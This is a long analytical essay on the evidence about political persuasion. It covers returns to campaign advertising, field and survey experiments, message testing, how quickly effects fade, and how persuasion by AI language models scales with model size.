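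Spenkuch and Toniatti also did not find that ads work less well in contested states than elsewhere, as we would expect them to if voters there had already seen more ads than could influence them. Sides and colleagues did not find that ads lost their effect in later elections, although campaigns were airing far more of them. The candidates' total spending on presidential television ads rose from $168 million in 2000 to $564 million in 2004.

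Brett Gordon and Wesley Hartmann studied the 2000 and 2004 presidential elections in 1,596 counties. To isolate the effect of advertising, they used the previous year's ad prices, because a market where airtime has become cheaper will get more political ads for reasons unrelated to how its residents feel about the candidates. They found that 1% more advertising gained a candidate about 0.03% more votes. Ten more ads per adult raised a candidate's vote by about 1.5% to 1.7%.

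The 0.03 figure could arise even if every ad gained the same number of votes, so it doesn't show whether advertising has reached saturation. Suppose a candidate has a million votes, 30,000 of them gained by equally effective ads. Then 1% more ads would gain 300 votes, which is 0.03% of a million. The figure is low because most people would have voted the same way without seeing any ads.

Gordon and Hartmann's model shows diminishing returns only because they assumed them. They entered advertising as a logarithm because its effects "likely exhibit diminishing marginal returns". Under this formula, the first ten ads that the average adult sees add about eight times as much to a candidate's appeal as ten more do after a hundred. That ratio comes from the formula, not from data on the 2000 and 2004 elections. Gordon and Hartmann (2016), in *Advertising Competition in Presidential Elections*,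 used the same formula again and reported that other functional forms gave similar results. Their conclusions therefore don't depend on assuming diminishing returns, but they also don't show that returns diminish.

In a 2012 interview, Hartmann told Snyder that contested states had already seen so much advertising that the effect of adding more "could be quite small". This was an expert's judgement, and Spenkuch and Toniatti's results for contested states, which include the 2012 election, give it little support.

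Still, the case for constant returns is weaker than it sounds, because the effects are so small that a decline in returns would be hard to detect. The presidential estimate of 0.018 points has a standard error of 0.005. If the border counties were split into equal halves with low and high advertising, the gain per 100 ads could, by my rough calculation, be about two-thirds smaller in the high-advertising half, and the difference might still be indistinguishable from chance. The studies give good reason to think that more presidential advertising still gains votes, but much less reason to think that its returns don't decline.

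### How constant and diminishing returns can both be true

Spenkuch and Toniatti acknowledge in a footnote that the effect of one more message must eventually fall to zero. The border studies describe the range of advertising that campaigns actually use, and campaigns have reasons to stop while more ads would still gain votes. In Gordon and Hartmann's model, a candidate buys ads in each market until the next one is no longer worth its price. An ad's worth depends on how many votes it gains and how likely the state is to decide the election. Gordon and Hartmann estimate that if the national popular vote chose the president, total advertising would have been 13% higher in the very close election of 2000 but 54% lower in 2004.

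Rivals also tend to match each other's advertising, so the places with the most ads are usually places where both sides advertise heavily and neither has a large lead. A candidate who airs 10,000 ads against 9,500, for example, leads by only 500. Elections in which one side airs 10,000 ads and the other almost none are rare, so the data provide little evidence of what would happen if one campaign alone increased its advertising several times over.

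The cost of gaining a vote also differs much more between offices than researchers have found it to change within any one office. Gaining a vote costs $365 in a presidential race and $125 in a governor's race. Comparing campaigns of different sizes can therefore make the returns to spending seem to diminish strongly, because the biggest campaigns are for the offices where voters are hardest to sway.

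This evidence counts against the assumption, in the simple model of reach and acceptance, that only the first impression on each voter matters. In the last two months of the 2008 campaign, the average adult saw about 45 ads for Barack Obama and almost 30 for John McCain. If the assumption were right, each campaign would have reached practically everyone with its first few ads and gained nothing from the rest. Voters evidently respond to more than one ad, perhaps because they ignore most of them, so that the fortieth is the first that some voters notice, or because later ads say something new.

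A fall in the price of advertising should then help a well-funded campaign more than the model predicts, because buying more ads would still gain it votes. If the whole cost of a presidential ad halved, $10 million would gain about 55,000 votes in a state instead of 27,000, as long as returns stayed constant and the other side did not respond. That cost includes airtime, which AI does little to make cheaper.

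The evidence on neglected races, where cheaper messages might matter most, covers only a limited range of advertising. In Sides and colleagues' data, the largest advantage either party had in any treasurer's race was about 1,000 ads. So nobody knows how soon returns would fall if cheaper persuasion brought these races as much advertising as presidential candidates already buy.

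## How far one campaign contact moves a voter

In a general election between a Democrat and a Republican, one letter, phone call, home visit or advertisement changes so few votes that most experiments cannot distinguish its effect from zero. The effects that researchers find for television are far too small for an experiment on a single ad to detect, but large enough to decide close elections. Campaigns can do somewhat better by testing several messages and running the best one. AI makes it cheap to write more messages to test, but the gain from each extra message falls quickly.

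### Forty-nine field experiments

The attention view relies on *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018), which pooled 40 field experiments on mail, phone calls, home visits and advertising, and added nine original studies. From the earlier experiments, Kalla and Broockman's best guess was that one contact in the last two months of a general election persuades about one voter in 800. They thought the evidence could support a figure of one in 175 at most.

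Conversations at the door seemed the most likely form of contact to work, but the eight earlier studies of personal contact near election day were very imprecise. Kalla and Broockman therefore partnered with Working America, a labour organisation that sends canvassers to voters' homes. It first recruited voters by mail for online surveys on many subjects, so that they would not connect the surveys with the visits. Canvassers then had either a persuasive or a placebo conversation, chosen at random, with whoever answered the door. Comparing only people who answered removed the noise from the many who never do.

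In the experiments that measured votes close to the 2016 election, the conversations reduced support for the campaign's side by about a quarter of a percentage point, with a standard error of one point. When Kalla and Broockman combined old and new studies, personal contact had an average effect of 0.58 points (95% confidence interval −0.50 to 1.66). Impersonal contact, such as mail and advertisements, had an average effect of 0.28 points (95% confidence interval −0.27 to 0.83).

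Poor canvassing does not explain these results. In Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic primary for mayor, the same organisation raised support for its candidate by about 11 points, nearly three times the average in other experiments on primaries. Earlier visits do not explain the results either, because the great majority of voters in the competitive 2016 races had received no other persuasive visit. Even the first visit had almost no effect, whereas it would have had the largest effect if returns had started high and then diminished.

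Kalla and Broockman's explanation is that by the autumn voters have already learned what they care to know from the news, and most of them vote by party label. Voters may therefore have all the information they want even if no canvasser has ever called. One result from North Carolina fits this well. After talking about the presidential and Senate races, canvassers left flyers about other contests, including a state Supreme Court race in which the candidates had no party labels. Support for the court candidate rose by about 9 points, while the conversations had no detectable effect on the presidential or Senate races. The court estimate has a standard error of 4 points, though, and some people may have had the flyer in view when they answered the survey.

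Kalla and Broockman found two exceptions in general elections. One is that contact months before the election often has an effect if researchers measure it immediately. In late August 2016, canvassing raised support for the Democratic Senate candidate in Ohio by about 6 points, but the gain had faded by election day.

Persuasion also seems possible when a candidate holds an unusually unpopular position and the other side works hard to find the voters who would object to it. Before the 2008 Senate election in Oregon, an abortion-rights group surveyed voters and wrote only to those who supported abortion rights. Many did not know that the Republican senator didn't consistently support them, and the letter shifted recipients' votes by about 4 points. In North Carolina, Working America tested a flyer that attacked the Republican governor over a law about which bathrooms transgender people could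 use. The flyer seemed to move Black voters toward the Democrat and white voters away from the Democrat, so the organisation dropped many white voters from its list.

Kalla and Broockman, in *What Election Campaigns Need to Learn to Persuade Voters*, report large gains from using early experiments in this way. In one state, better targeting produced an extra 5.6 votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race. These gains come from comparisons over time between voters canvassers did and did not reach, which are less reliable than a randomized trial, and Kalla and Broockman warn that the exceptions could be flukes. The method is also hard to expand, because most voters do not answer surveys and a campaign that has already spoken to its most persuadable voters must move on to less promising ones.

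### What one advertisement does in a survey

A single advertisement has a small effect even in survey experiments, which show the ad directly to participants. In *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 presidential campaign in 59 experiments on about 34,000 people. In each of 29 weeks, they showed new participants one or two current ads, or a car insurance ad for comparison. The average ad moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.7, and moved ratings of the candidate by 0.05 on a five-point scale. Attack ads and positive ads had about the same effect, and Democrats, Republicans and independents responded by similar amounts.

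Coppock and colleagues also compared contested states, where people see many more political ads, with the rest of the country. They found no difference and suggest that an extra ad may work equally well however many others people see, but their evidence is weak. Ads changed ratings of the candidates by similar amounts in both groups of states, but the estimated effect on voting intentions was 1.7 points smaller in contested states, with a standard error of 1 point. That estimate is consistent both with no difference and with ads having no effect on voting intentions where voters have already seen many.

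In *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024) analysed a much larger collection of experiments, in which Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns had tested 617 video ads on more than 500,000 people in 2018 and 2020. The testing company, Swayable, supplied every experiment that met their criteria, so nobody could hide disappointing results. Several of the researchers worked for Swayable, which sells such tests. The average ad moved voting intentions by 2.3 points in 2018, when no presidential race was on the ballot. In 2020 it moved them by 1.2 points in races below the presidency and by 0.8 points in the presidential race. As with television spending, the effects were larger in races for lower offices.

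### Whole advertising campaigns online

A pollster once said that experiments on single ads are like testing whether potato chips are unhealthy by feeding people one chip. Two studies of the 2020 presidential election avoid this problem by varying months or weeks of advertising instead of a single ad.

Acronym, a left-leaning organisation, spent $8.9 million over eight months on online ads against Donald Trump and for Joe Biden. It targeted voters in five contested states whom its models rated as persuadable, and withheld the ads from a random control group. *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* (Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues, 2023) compared turnout among two million of these voters. Targeted voters whom the platforms could identify saw an average of 754 ads each. Turnout was 0.06 points lower in the targeted group than in the control group (standard error 0.12). It was 0.4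 points higher among targeted voters who leaned toward Biden and 0.3 points lower among those who leaned toward Trump, a difference just large enough to be statistically significant. *A Comment on 'A 2 Million-Person, Campaign-Wide Field Experiment'* (Geissler, Maarouf and colleagues, 2025) reproduced these results, although another statistical method gave larger effects.

This experiment can show whether ads affected turnout, but not whether they changed anyone's choice of candidate, because public records show who voted but not for whom. A news report, *Study of massive 2020 digital ad campaign to impact US presidential race* (2023), states that 0.4% more people voted for Biden, which the experiment could not measure. The analysis also leaves out voters over 55, because Acronym did not keep the full list of people it had targeted. The platforms identified only about 60% of the targeted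 group, so the effect on people who saw the ads was probably about 1.7 times as large as the measured effect.

Turnout alone would have been an expensive way to gain votes. Acronym spent about $2.70 per targeted voter. If every extra voter chose Biden and every voter who stayed home would have chosen Trump, Acronym paid about $770 for each vote it added to Biden's margin among the two groups of leaners, compared with about $170 for television in Spenkuch and Toniatti's estimate. The campaign was a good investment only if it also changed people's minds.

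In the other study, *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026) worked with Meta to remove political ads from some users' feeds for the six weeks before the election. The experiment included about 37,000 Facebook users and 26,000 Instagram users. Facebook users who kept their ads saw an average of 23 political ads a week. Removing political ads had no detectable effect on any of nine main outcomes, including turnout, vote choice, knowledge of politics and feelings toward the other party.

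The finding of "no detectable effect" on Facebook still leaves room for a valuable one. The ads gained the party that ran them an estimated 0.020 net votes per user, with an interval from −0.002 to 0.042. A switch between candidates counts as two net votes. Two net votes per hundred people would be valuable to a presidential campaign, especially since the extra ads for each user's own party cost only about $1.39 per user. That is about 14 net votes per $1,000, with an interval from slightly below zero to 30. Allcott and colleagues put television at about six. Their result is therefore compatible with Facebook ads having no effect, matching television or being five times as effective per dollar.

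The result also depends on how campaigns used Facebook. Nearly half of the presidential ads asked for donations, only about a quarter tried to persuade, and most went to the party's own supporters. A campaign that used the platform mainly to persuade undecided voters might have got a different result.

### Why an average near zero fits the television results

Spenkuch and Toniatti found that seeing about 22 more ads for one candidate than for the other moved the vote margin by half a point. That is 0.023 points of margin per ad, or about 0.011 points of vote share. Kalla and Broockman's interval for impersonal contact runs from −0.27 to 0.83 points, which includes 0.011. It would also include an effect nineteen times as large, and an ad in a state treasurer race has roughly nineteen times the effect of one in a presidential race.

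Detecting an effect of 0.011 points with the usual reliability would take around 300 million people in each group, more than there are American voters. Adjusting for how people voted in the past would only reduce this to tens of millions. Experiments on single ads have shown that the effect is not large, but they will probably never show whether it is zero or as small as the television studies imply.

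That distinction matters because campaigns reach many people many times, so an effect that looks negligible in an experiment can add up. If an ad with this effect reaches five million voters once, it gains about 570 votes. Forty such ads gain about 23,000 votes, which could decide a close state, if each works as well as the first.

Hewitt and colleagues reconciled survey and field evidence by setting the average effect of real ads to match the cost per vote that Sides and colleagues had estimated for television. *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* restates their result: an ad that moves people by 1.5 points in a survey moves them by about 0.015 points in the field, or 1% as much. When Chen and colleagues asked experts about YouTube ads, the median answer was 14%. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the 1% also allows for fading, but the gap is wide enough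 to change any forecast based on survey experiments. Nobody knows which figure, if either, applies to conversations with AI.

The kind of race explains part of the remaining difference. Kalla and Broockman's average of zero applies to general elections with party labels, and they found clear effects in primaries and ballot measures. They report that the zero average holds for every level of office, which seems to conflict with the larger television effects in races for lower offices. But the experiments on those offices are too few and imprecise to rule out effects of that size. Treasurer candidates usually run under a party label too, which suggests that the label limits persuasion but doesn't prevent it.

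### What testing messages is worth

All these averages include bad messages, so a campaign that could find its best ad in advance would beat the average, by an amount that depends on how much ads differ. After removing variation due to chance, Hewitt and colleagues estimated that the standard deviation of the ads' true effects was 1.4 points in 2018, 0.5 points in down-ballot races in 2020 and 0.3 points in the presidential race. Each is very roughly half the average effect, so an ad 50% better than average is not unusual.

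Picking that ad by judgement is difficult. Hewitt and colleagues checked whether tone, emotion, the type of speaker, the use of facts and other features predicted which ads worked. Almost none of them predicted this consistently, and features that helped in 2018 often made no difference in 2020. In a 2024 study, David Broockman, Joshua Kalla and colleagues asked people who work in political persuasion to predict which messages would do best in survey experiments. These practitioners did barely better than chance, and hardly better than members of the public.

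Testing is therefore worth paying for. Hewitt and colleagues simulated Senate campaigns with media budgets between $500,000 and $5 million, in which each ad cost $15,000 to produce and $2.50 per participant to test. When the simulated ads varied in effectiveness as much as the real ones, the best strategy was to spend 10% to 13% of the budget on making and testing alternatives. If the ads had hardly varied, it would have been best to spend nothing on this. The researchers assumed that an ad that does 50% better than average in a survey also does 50% better on television, which nobody has checked directly.

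### Whether writing more messages raises the average

AI could cut the $15,000 to almost nothing, which would let a campaign test hundreds of versions instead of a handful. If the versions' true effects follow a normal distribution, the best of 10 is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 about 2.5, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. Each tenfold increase in the number of versions adds less than the one before.

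Errors in testing reduce these gains, because the version that scores highest is often a lucky one. The true effect that a campaign can expect from its winner is

expected effect = average effect + (standard deviation × steps above the mean × accuracy)

where "steps" is the 1.5, 2.5 or 3.2 above. Accuracy is the correlation between the test scores and the true effects. It equals the standard deviation of the true effects divided by that of the scores, which also contain sampling error.

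The table applies this to presidential ads, using Hewitt and colleagues' unrounded average of 0.85 points and standard deviation of 0.34. It assumes answers vary by 20 points for reasons the test cannot account for. In the archive, campaigns tested each presidential ad on an average of 717 people.

| Versions | Effect of the winner, perfect tests | 717 people per version | 7,170 people shared among all versions |
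|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.37 points | 1.07 points | 1.07 points |
| 100 | 1.70 points | 1.20 points | 0.97 points |
| 1,000 | 1.95 points | 1.31 points | 0.90 points |

With realistic tests, choosing the best of ten ads gains about a quarter over the average ad. Testing a hundred ads instead of ten adds 0.14 points, and testing a thousand adds another 0.10. At $2.50 per participant, the tests cost about $18,000 for ten ads, $180,000 for a hundred and $1.8 million for a thousand.

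In the last column, a campaign writes more versions without paying for more participants. The winner gets worse because each version's score becomes mostly noise. A campaign that had AI write a thousand ads and tested each on seven people would end up with one barely better than average. Tests that drop weak versions early and concentrate on the promising ones would do better, but they would still need participants.

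AI may help mainly by making modest testing affordable. Producing ten ads at $15,000 each used to cost $150,000, far more than the $18,000 for testing them. But the benefit depends on how much advertising the campaign then buys. An ad that works 25% better is worth about $13,000 to a campaign with $50,000 of airtime, which doesn't cover the tests, and about $1.3 million to one with $5 million. This supports Hewitt and colleagues' conclusion that testing mostly helps campaigns that already have money. Many of those campaigns already test their ads, so AI would add only the smaller gains further down the table for them.

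The calculation could be wrong in either direction. Versions from a single AI model may be more alike than ads from different consultants, which would reduce the standard deviation and therefore the gain. The estimate for a thousand versions also depends on the extreme end of the distribution, where there is little evidence. But an AI that could accurately predict which messages work best would remove most of the cost of testing, and one that wrote better messages would raise their average effect, which choosing among existing messages cannot do.

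## What repeated messages add and how fast effects fade

A campaign that has found a good ad usually shows it to the same people many times. Limited evidence suggests that later showings mostly preserve what the first one gained, because much of an ad's effect on voters' choice of candidate fades within days. Steady spending then holds support steady instead of building it, and the last week of a campaign matters far more than any other.

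### What a second message does

Few experiments have compared one exposure to a political message with several. The political scientists Matthew Baum, Adam Berinsky and colleagues did so with partisan news. In November 2017 they recruited 7,385 Americans for a survey in three waves, each a week apart. In the first two waves, half the participants chose what to read, and the other half read a randomly assigned article: a Fox News piece against legalising marijuana, an MSNBC piece in favour of it, or a piece about grocery shopping.

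People who read the same outlet's article in both waves did not clearly change their views more than people who read about groceries first, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out much. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of reading Fox in both waves runs from about −5 to 5.7 times the effect of reading it once. Each of the nine combinations of articles had at most 148 readers.

Baum and colleagues then calculated that a conclusive experiment would need about 12,000 people in the simplest design and 36,000 in the original one, even if the second Fox article worked as well as the first. It would need more if the second article worked less well, which they think is likely.

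*Repeated Messaging Increases the Durability of Political Persuasion* reports a five-wave study of 2,588 people who received either one or three messages about climate change. Three messages persuaded people no more than one did, but the effect lasted longer. A week later, 83% of the effect remained among people who had received three messages, compared with 32% among those who had received one. After eight weeks the difference had disappeared. An article in Communication Currents describes a similar pattern for news stories that present an issue from one angle. People who had read several such stories were still influenced four weeks after the last one, while the effect of a single story was gone after six weeks.

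Repetition can also put people off. So and Song showed 845 people repeated messages about climate change. According to a summary by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, people well disposed toward scientific authority found the messages easier to understand with repetition and became more supportive of action, while people hostile to it found them more tiring and became less supportive. Repeating a message to everyone may therefore reduce support among the people a campaign most needs to persuade, even as it increases support among those already sympathetic.

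Commercial advertising provides better evidence on the shape of the curve. In 2015, Susanne Schmidt and Martin Eisend pooled laboratory experiments on repeated ads. Attitudes toward the brand peaked at about ten exposures, and memory of the ad improved steadily up to at least the eighth. Laboratory participants probably notice every showing, so ten exposures there may correspond to many more on television.

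Returns to repeated ads may diminish sooner for candidates than for consumer products. A soft drink ad can pay for itself if it prompts a purchase that day, and a buyer who likes the drink may keep buying it without seeing another ad. A candidate can win votes only once, after opponents and journalists have spent weeks giving voters reasons to reconsider. Acronym's 2020 online campaign showed each voter hundreds of ads on average but did not detectably change overall turnout.

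### How quickly the effects fade

The best experiment on how fast ads' effects fade took place early in the 2006 campaign for governor of Texas. In *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads*, Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues (2011) randomized about $2 million of television and radio advertising for the incumbent, Rick Perry. They chose at random when the television ads would start in each of 18 media markets and how often they would run. Interviewers phoned about 1,000 registered voters a day and contacted them again about a month after the ads ended.

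A week of television ads, enough for the average viewer to see about ten, raised Perry's standing by 4.73 percentage points. A week later the effect was −0.17 points, effectively zero. Radio ads had no significant effect. J-PAL's *The Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads*, a summary of the experiment, puts the cost at less than $5 for each voter persuaded. That figure can't be compared directly with the $125 that Sides and colleagues estimate for a vote in a race for governor, because the change in opinion lasted only about a week and the primary was in March, weeks after the ads had stopped.

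The ad's content may explain some of the fading. It showed landscapes and ordinary Texans while Perry talked about pride in the state, so it gave viewers little to remember. Gerber and colleagues think it worked by priming, meaning it briefly brought favourable thoughts about Perry to mind without changing viewers' settled opinion of him.

Hill, Lo and colleagues (2013), in *How Quickly We Forget*, measured how fast the effects of ads fade in ordinary campaigns. They linked daily records of television advertising to interviews with about 12,000 people before the 2000 presidential election, and with 3,002 people in nine media markets before the 2006 elections for governor, Senate and House. In the presidential race, an ad that aired on the day of the interview had 38 times as much effect as the average ad from the previous six weeks. Ads had no effect on people who reported watching no television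 news, which suggests that the ads themselves caused the measured effects.

Hill and colleagues estimated that a presidential ad loses half its effect in about four days. This figure is uncertain, because different mathematical curves gave half-lives from two to eleven days. About 5% to 10% of the effect remained after six weeks. In races for lower offices, ads had a larger immediate effect but a half-life of only one or two days, and the study detected no lasting effect. Few of those races had much early advertising, however, so lasting effects would have been hard to find.

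Hill and colleagues repeated the analysis with county election results from 2000 to see whether short-lived opinions affect votes as well as survey answers. Ads from the day before the election had about 28 times as much effect on the vote as the average ad from the preceding weeks, so people act on short-lived opinions if they vote before those opinions fade.

Their explanation is that people form political opinions in two ways. Some people adjust a running judgement each time they learn something, and keep the judgement after forgetting the details. Most rely on whatever comes to mind when someone asks, which is often the latest ad. This would explain why the effects in down-ballot races are larger and shorter-lived, since people who care less about a race are more likely to answer from recent memory.

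Changes in opinion seem to last longer on policies than on candidates. Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018), in *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, found that reading one opinion article moved people by about half a point on a seven-point scale, and that an effect lasted at least a month. In a later experiment by Baum and colleagues, about half the effect of an MSNBC video in favour of breaking up large technology companies remained after a week, while the effect of a Fox article against breaking them up had disappeared. An article or a long conversation that supplies reasons may have a more lasting effect than a thirty-second ad, and voters probably hear fewer rebuttals about an obscure policy than about a presidential candidate.

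### Why steady spending stops adding votes

Suppose a week of advertising gains g points of support, and whatever a campaign has gained halves every week. After the first week the campaign is ahead by g. A week later half of that remains and the new ads add another g, which makes 1.5g. The next totals are 1.75g and 1.875g. After n weeks the total is

g × (1 + ½ + ¼ + … + ½ⁿ⁻¹) = 2g × (1 − ½ⁿ)

This approaches 2g but never passes it. At 2g, the campaign loses g each week and gains g back, so all its spending replaces what voters forget. More generally, if a share r of the effect survives each week, the ceiling is g ÷ (1 − r). The table shows how much the half-life matters.

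| Half-life | Share left after a week | Total after eight weeks | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 days | 4% | 1.04g | 1.04g |
| 4 days | 30% | 1.42g | 1.42g |
| 1 week | 50% | 1.99g | 2g |
| 4 weeks | 84% | 4.71g | 6.29g |
| No fading | 100% | 8g | None |

With a half-life of a week or less, a campaign that advertises for eight weeks spends eight times as much as one that advertises only in the last week, but ends up at most twice as far ahead. Comparing the two would show strongly diminishing returns, even if every ad had worked equally well on the day it aired. The ceiling limits only what a campaign can gain by advertising for more weeks. If the campaign doubles its weekly advertising and returns within the week are constant, both g and the ceiling double.

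Hill and colleagues estimate a milder version of this pattern. They simulated a race in which the average voter sees two ads a day for one candidate and one for the other. In a presidential election, six weeks of this adds 2.9 points to the heavier advertiser's share of the vote, and about half of that gain comes from the last week. If the effect had a constant half-life of four days, the last week would contribute about 70%, so part of the effect must fade much more slowly than the rest.

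Hill and colleagues' study provides less evidence about how the effect changes as more ads run in a single day, because they, like Gordon and Hartmann, assumed diminishing returns by entering each day's ads as a logarithm.

### Steady advertising and a late burst

A campaign that can afford eight weeks of advertising at an ordinary level could instead spend all the money in the last week. If the effect of advertising halves each week, the steady plan ends with 1.99 times the gain from one ordinary week. The burst ends with 8 times that gain if returns within a week are constant. The steady plan is better only if eight times the advertising in one week produces less than twice the gain.

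Between these extremes, a mixture does best. Suppose quadrupling a week's advertising doubles the support it gains. The burst then ends at 2.83g, while the best plan ends at 3.27g. That plan spends three-quarters of the money in the last week, three-quarters of the remainder in the week before, and so on.

Hill and colleagues similarly advise poorly funded candidates in lower races to save their money for the end of the campaign, even if opponents dominate the airwaves until then. "Votes, it appears, can be rented in these elections but not bought," they write. Their example is Meg Whitman, who outspent Jerry Brown by $140 million to $25 million in the 2010 race for governor of California, mostly on summer advertising. Whitman led until mid-September and lost soundly. A single race is weak evidence, and a Republican might have lost California anyway.

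A late burst misses everyone who has already voted, which is a serious drawback where many people vote early. Voters also seem harder to persuade late in a campaign. In Kalla and Broockman's experiments, personal contact in general elections worked better months ahead than in the final weeks. But the effects of early contact can fade before election day, as they did in Ohio in 2016.

### If AI made constant contact cheap

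If the effects of AI conversations faded like those of television ads, constant contact would add less than one might expect. Suppose one conversation makes a voter g more favourable and this effect halves every week. A voter who talked to a campaign's AI every week for a year would end up 2g more favourable, compared with g for a voter who had only the final week's conversation, so the other 51 conversations together would add no more than the last one.

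AI might help a campaign more by making a late burst of conversations possible, since the number of human callers would no longer limit how many voters it could speak to in the final weekend. Constant contact is more clearly useful outside elections, such as when a group needs to keep public support for a policy high through months of legislative debate. AI could make that contact affordable.

A small lasting effect would make a long campaign much more valuable if new gains add to old ones. Suppose 10% of each week's gain never fades and the rest halves weekly. The total is then about 2.6g after eight weeks and 7g after a year, and it keeps rising by 0.1g a week. There is some evidence of lasting effects. Hackenburg and colleagues found that part of the effect of an AI conversation remained after a month, and *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports a small remainder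 after several months. But gains may not add up. In the climate experiment, three messages persuaded people no more than one. If AI conversations work the same way, weekly contact would keep the total gain at g, and a lasting share would only make that gain cheaper to maintain.

No published experiment appears to have measured how persuasion grows as an AI argues for the same position with the same person many times. *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) collected four weekly conversations on a single topic, such as climate change, from each of 770 Italians. Everyone had all four, so the study has no comparison group to show what the later ones added. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) compared 21 sessions over four weeks with a single session, and some participants discussed British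 policy, but it varied how hard the AI tried to form a relationship, not how hard it argued. The friendlier versions were initially 11 points more engaging than the colder ones, but only 4 points more by the twentieth session.

In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) had 67 people discuss news items with a persuasive AI over a month. The AI helped them judge the items they discussed, but by the fourth week they had become worse at judging new ones alone. The small sample makes this finding tentative. Kalla's eight-week field experiment comes closest to a political test, but its chatbot argued only when the subject came up naturally.

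Evidence from single sittings hints at diminishing returns. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) describes a quiz experiment in which one AI model began about 7 points more persuasive than humans, but its advantage shrank by about 0.8 points with each further question. At that rate, the advantage would be gone after nine further questions. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) reports that people changed their stance less often as a conversation with an AI went on, and seldom after the twentieth turn. Neither result shows what happens over a campaign, because someone who stops changing their stance after an hour might change it again the following week.

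The sample size that stopped Baum and colleagues may be less of an obstacle for AI experiments. The number of people an experiment needs falls with the square of the effect size. If one AI conversation moved people three times as much as the Fox article did, the simplest design would need about 1,350 people instead of 12,146. Keeping participants for the whole experiment may be harder. Kirk and colleagues kept 89% of the participants in their month-long study, but only 814 of the 2,644 people who registered for Talk2AI finished all four conversations.

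## Whether larger AI models persuade more

Larger AI models persuade somewhat more than smaller ones, but the gain from extra size shrinks quickly. In the largest experiments on the question, a tenfold increase in training computation added about 1.6 points to the persuasive effect of a conversation. One update to an existing model, which apparently didn't change its size, added more than twice that.

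### Single messages

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, tested whether larger models write more persuasive messages. They had each of 24 language models write three messages of about 200 words on each of ten American policy questions, such as whether to abolish the electoral college. In April and May 2024 they recruited 25,982 American adults online. Some read one of the 720 AI messages, some read a message by human researchers, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated how much they agreed with the policy.

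GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus were among the most capable commercial models of the time. The other 22 were open models, which anyone can download, with between 70 million and 72 billion parameters. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and their count is a common measure of its size. Differences in post-training could have hidden the effect of size, so the researchers post-trained all 22 open models on the same 10,000 examples of following instructions.

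A message from a model of average size moved readers by 5.8 points. A tenfold increase in parameters added about 2.9 points (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 4.3). The two commercial models, which the researchers assumed had at least 300 billion parameters, were not significantly more persuasive than an open model with 7 billion. No model's messages were significantly more persuasive than the human-written ones.

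These results don't settle whether persuasiveness keeps rising slowly as models grow or levels off. The researchers had planned to fit a logarithmic curve, which has no ceiling. When they later tried other shapes, a curve that levels off fit best. On that curve, a model with 30 trillion parameters would write messages only 1.25 points more persuasive than one with 300 billion. Under a power law, the gain could be as much as 5 points. Yet all three curves predicted the results of models left out of the fitting almost equally well, with average errors of 1.40 for the curve that levels off, 1.47 for the logarithmic curve and 1.51 for the power law.

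The 2024 preprint, *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion*, claimed both a logarithmic scaling law and an "imminent ceiling", which are inconsistent because a logarithmic curve has no upper limit. The published version drops the law and suggests only that a ceiling may be near.

The stronger argument for a ceiling is that larger models seem to have done better because they more reliably completed the basic task. The researchers checked whether each message was in readable English, kept to the subject and argued for the right side. The smallest models often failed at this, and models that averaged two or fewer of the three requirements seemed to persuade nobody. The commercial models already met all three every time. After the researchers adjusted for this score, size no longer significantly predicted how persuasive a model was. Message length, reading level, emotional language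 and moral language didn't predict it either.

If that explanation is right, size mattered because small models could not do the task, and a model that already writes competently would gain little from being larger. But the researchers did not plan this analysis in advance, and they warn against drawing strong conclusions from it. Size and basic competence rise together, so adjusting for competence can hide a real effect of size, especially with only 24 models.

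A campaign's choice of message may matter more than its choice of model. After accounting for the model and the issue, the messages' effects had a standard deviation of 3.4 points, more than the gain from ten times the parameters. Some of that spread probably comes from the weakest models' failures, so a campaign using a good model would see less variation.

In the preprint, Hackenburg and colleagues report that larger models were clearly more persuasive than smaller ones on veterans' health care, where effects were large, but only slightly more persuasive on affirmative action, where effects were small. They suggest that a larger model may increase persuasion by a similar percentage on every issue. If that also holds for elections, a larger model would add very little in a presidential race, where every message has a tiny effect.

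### Conversations

Hackenburg and colleagues next studied conversations, in three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement before and after exchanging typed messages with an AI that argued for a chosen position. They could leave after two turns with full pay, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. The detailed figures below come from the preprint. The version that *Science* published in December 2025, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, has the same sample and headline results.

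This time the researchers measured size by the computation used in initial training. For open models they multiplied the number of parameters by the amount of training text, and for commercial models they used outside estimates. The largest model, Grok 3, used about 64,000 times as much computation as the smallest.

Across all models, each tenfold increase in computation added 1.59 points (interval 1.07 to 2.13). Among open models with identical post-training, it added 1.83 points. A more flexible curve did not predict the results significantly better than a logarithmic one, so there was no clear sign of a ceiling within this range.

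Among models that had their developers' own post-training, the gain was only 0.32 points, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85. This group shows no reliable benefit from size, but the interval includes the overall figure of 1.59, so size may still help after a company has finished training its model. Still, size poorly predicts which commercial model will persuade most. A version of GPT-4o from March 2025 moved people by 11.8 points, compared with 10.5 for GPT-4.5 and 9.1 for Grok 3, both of which are probably much larger.

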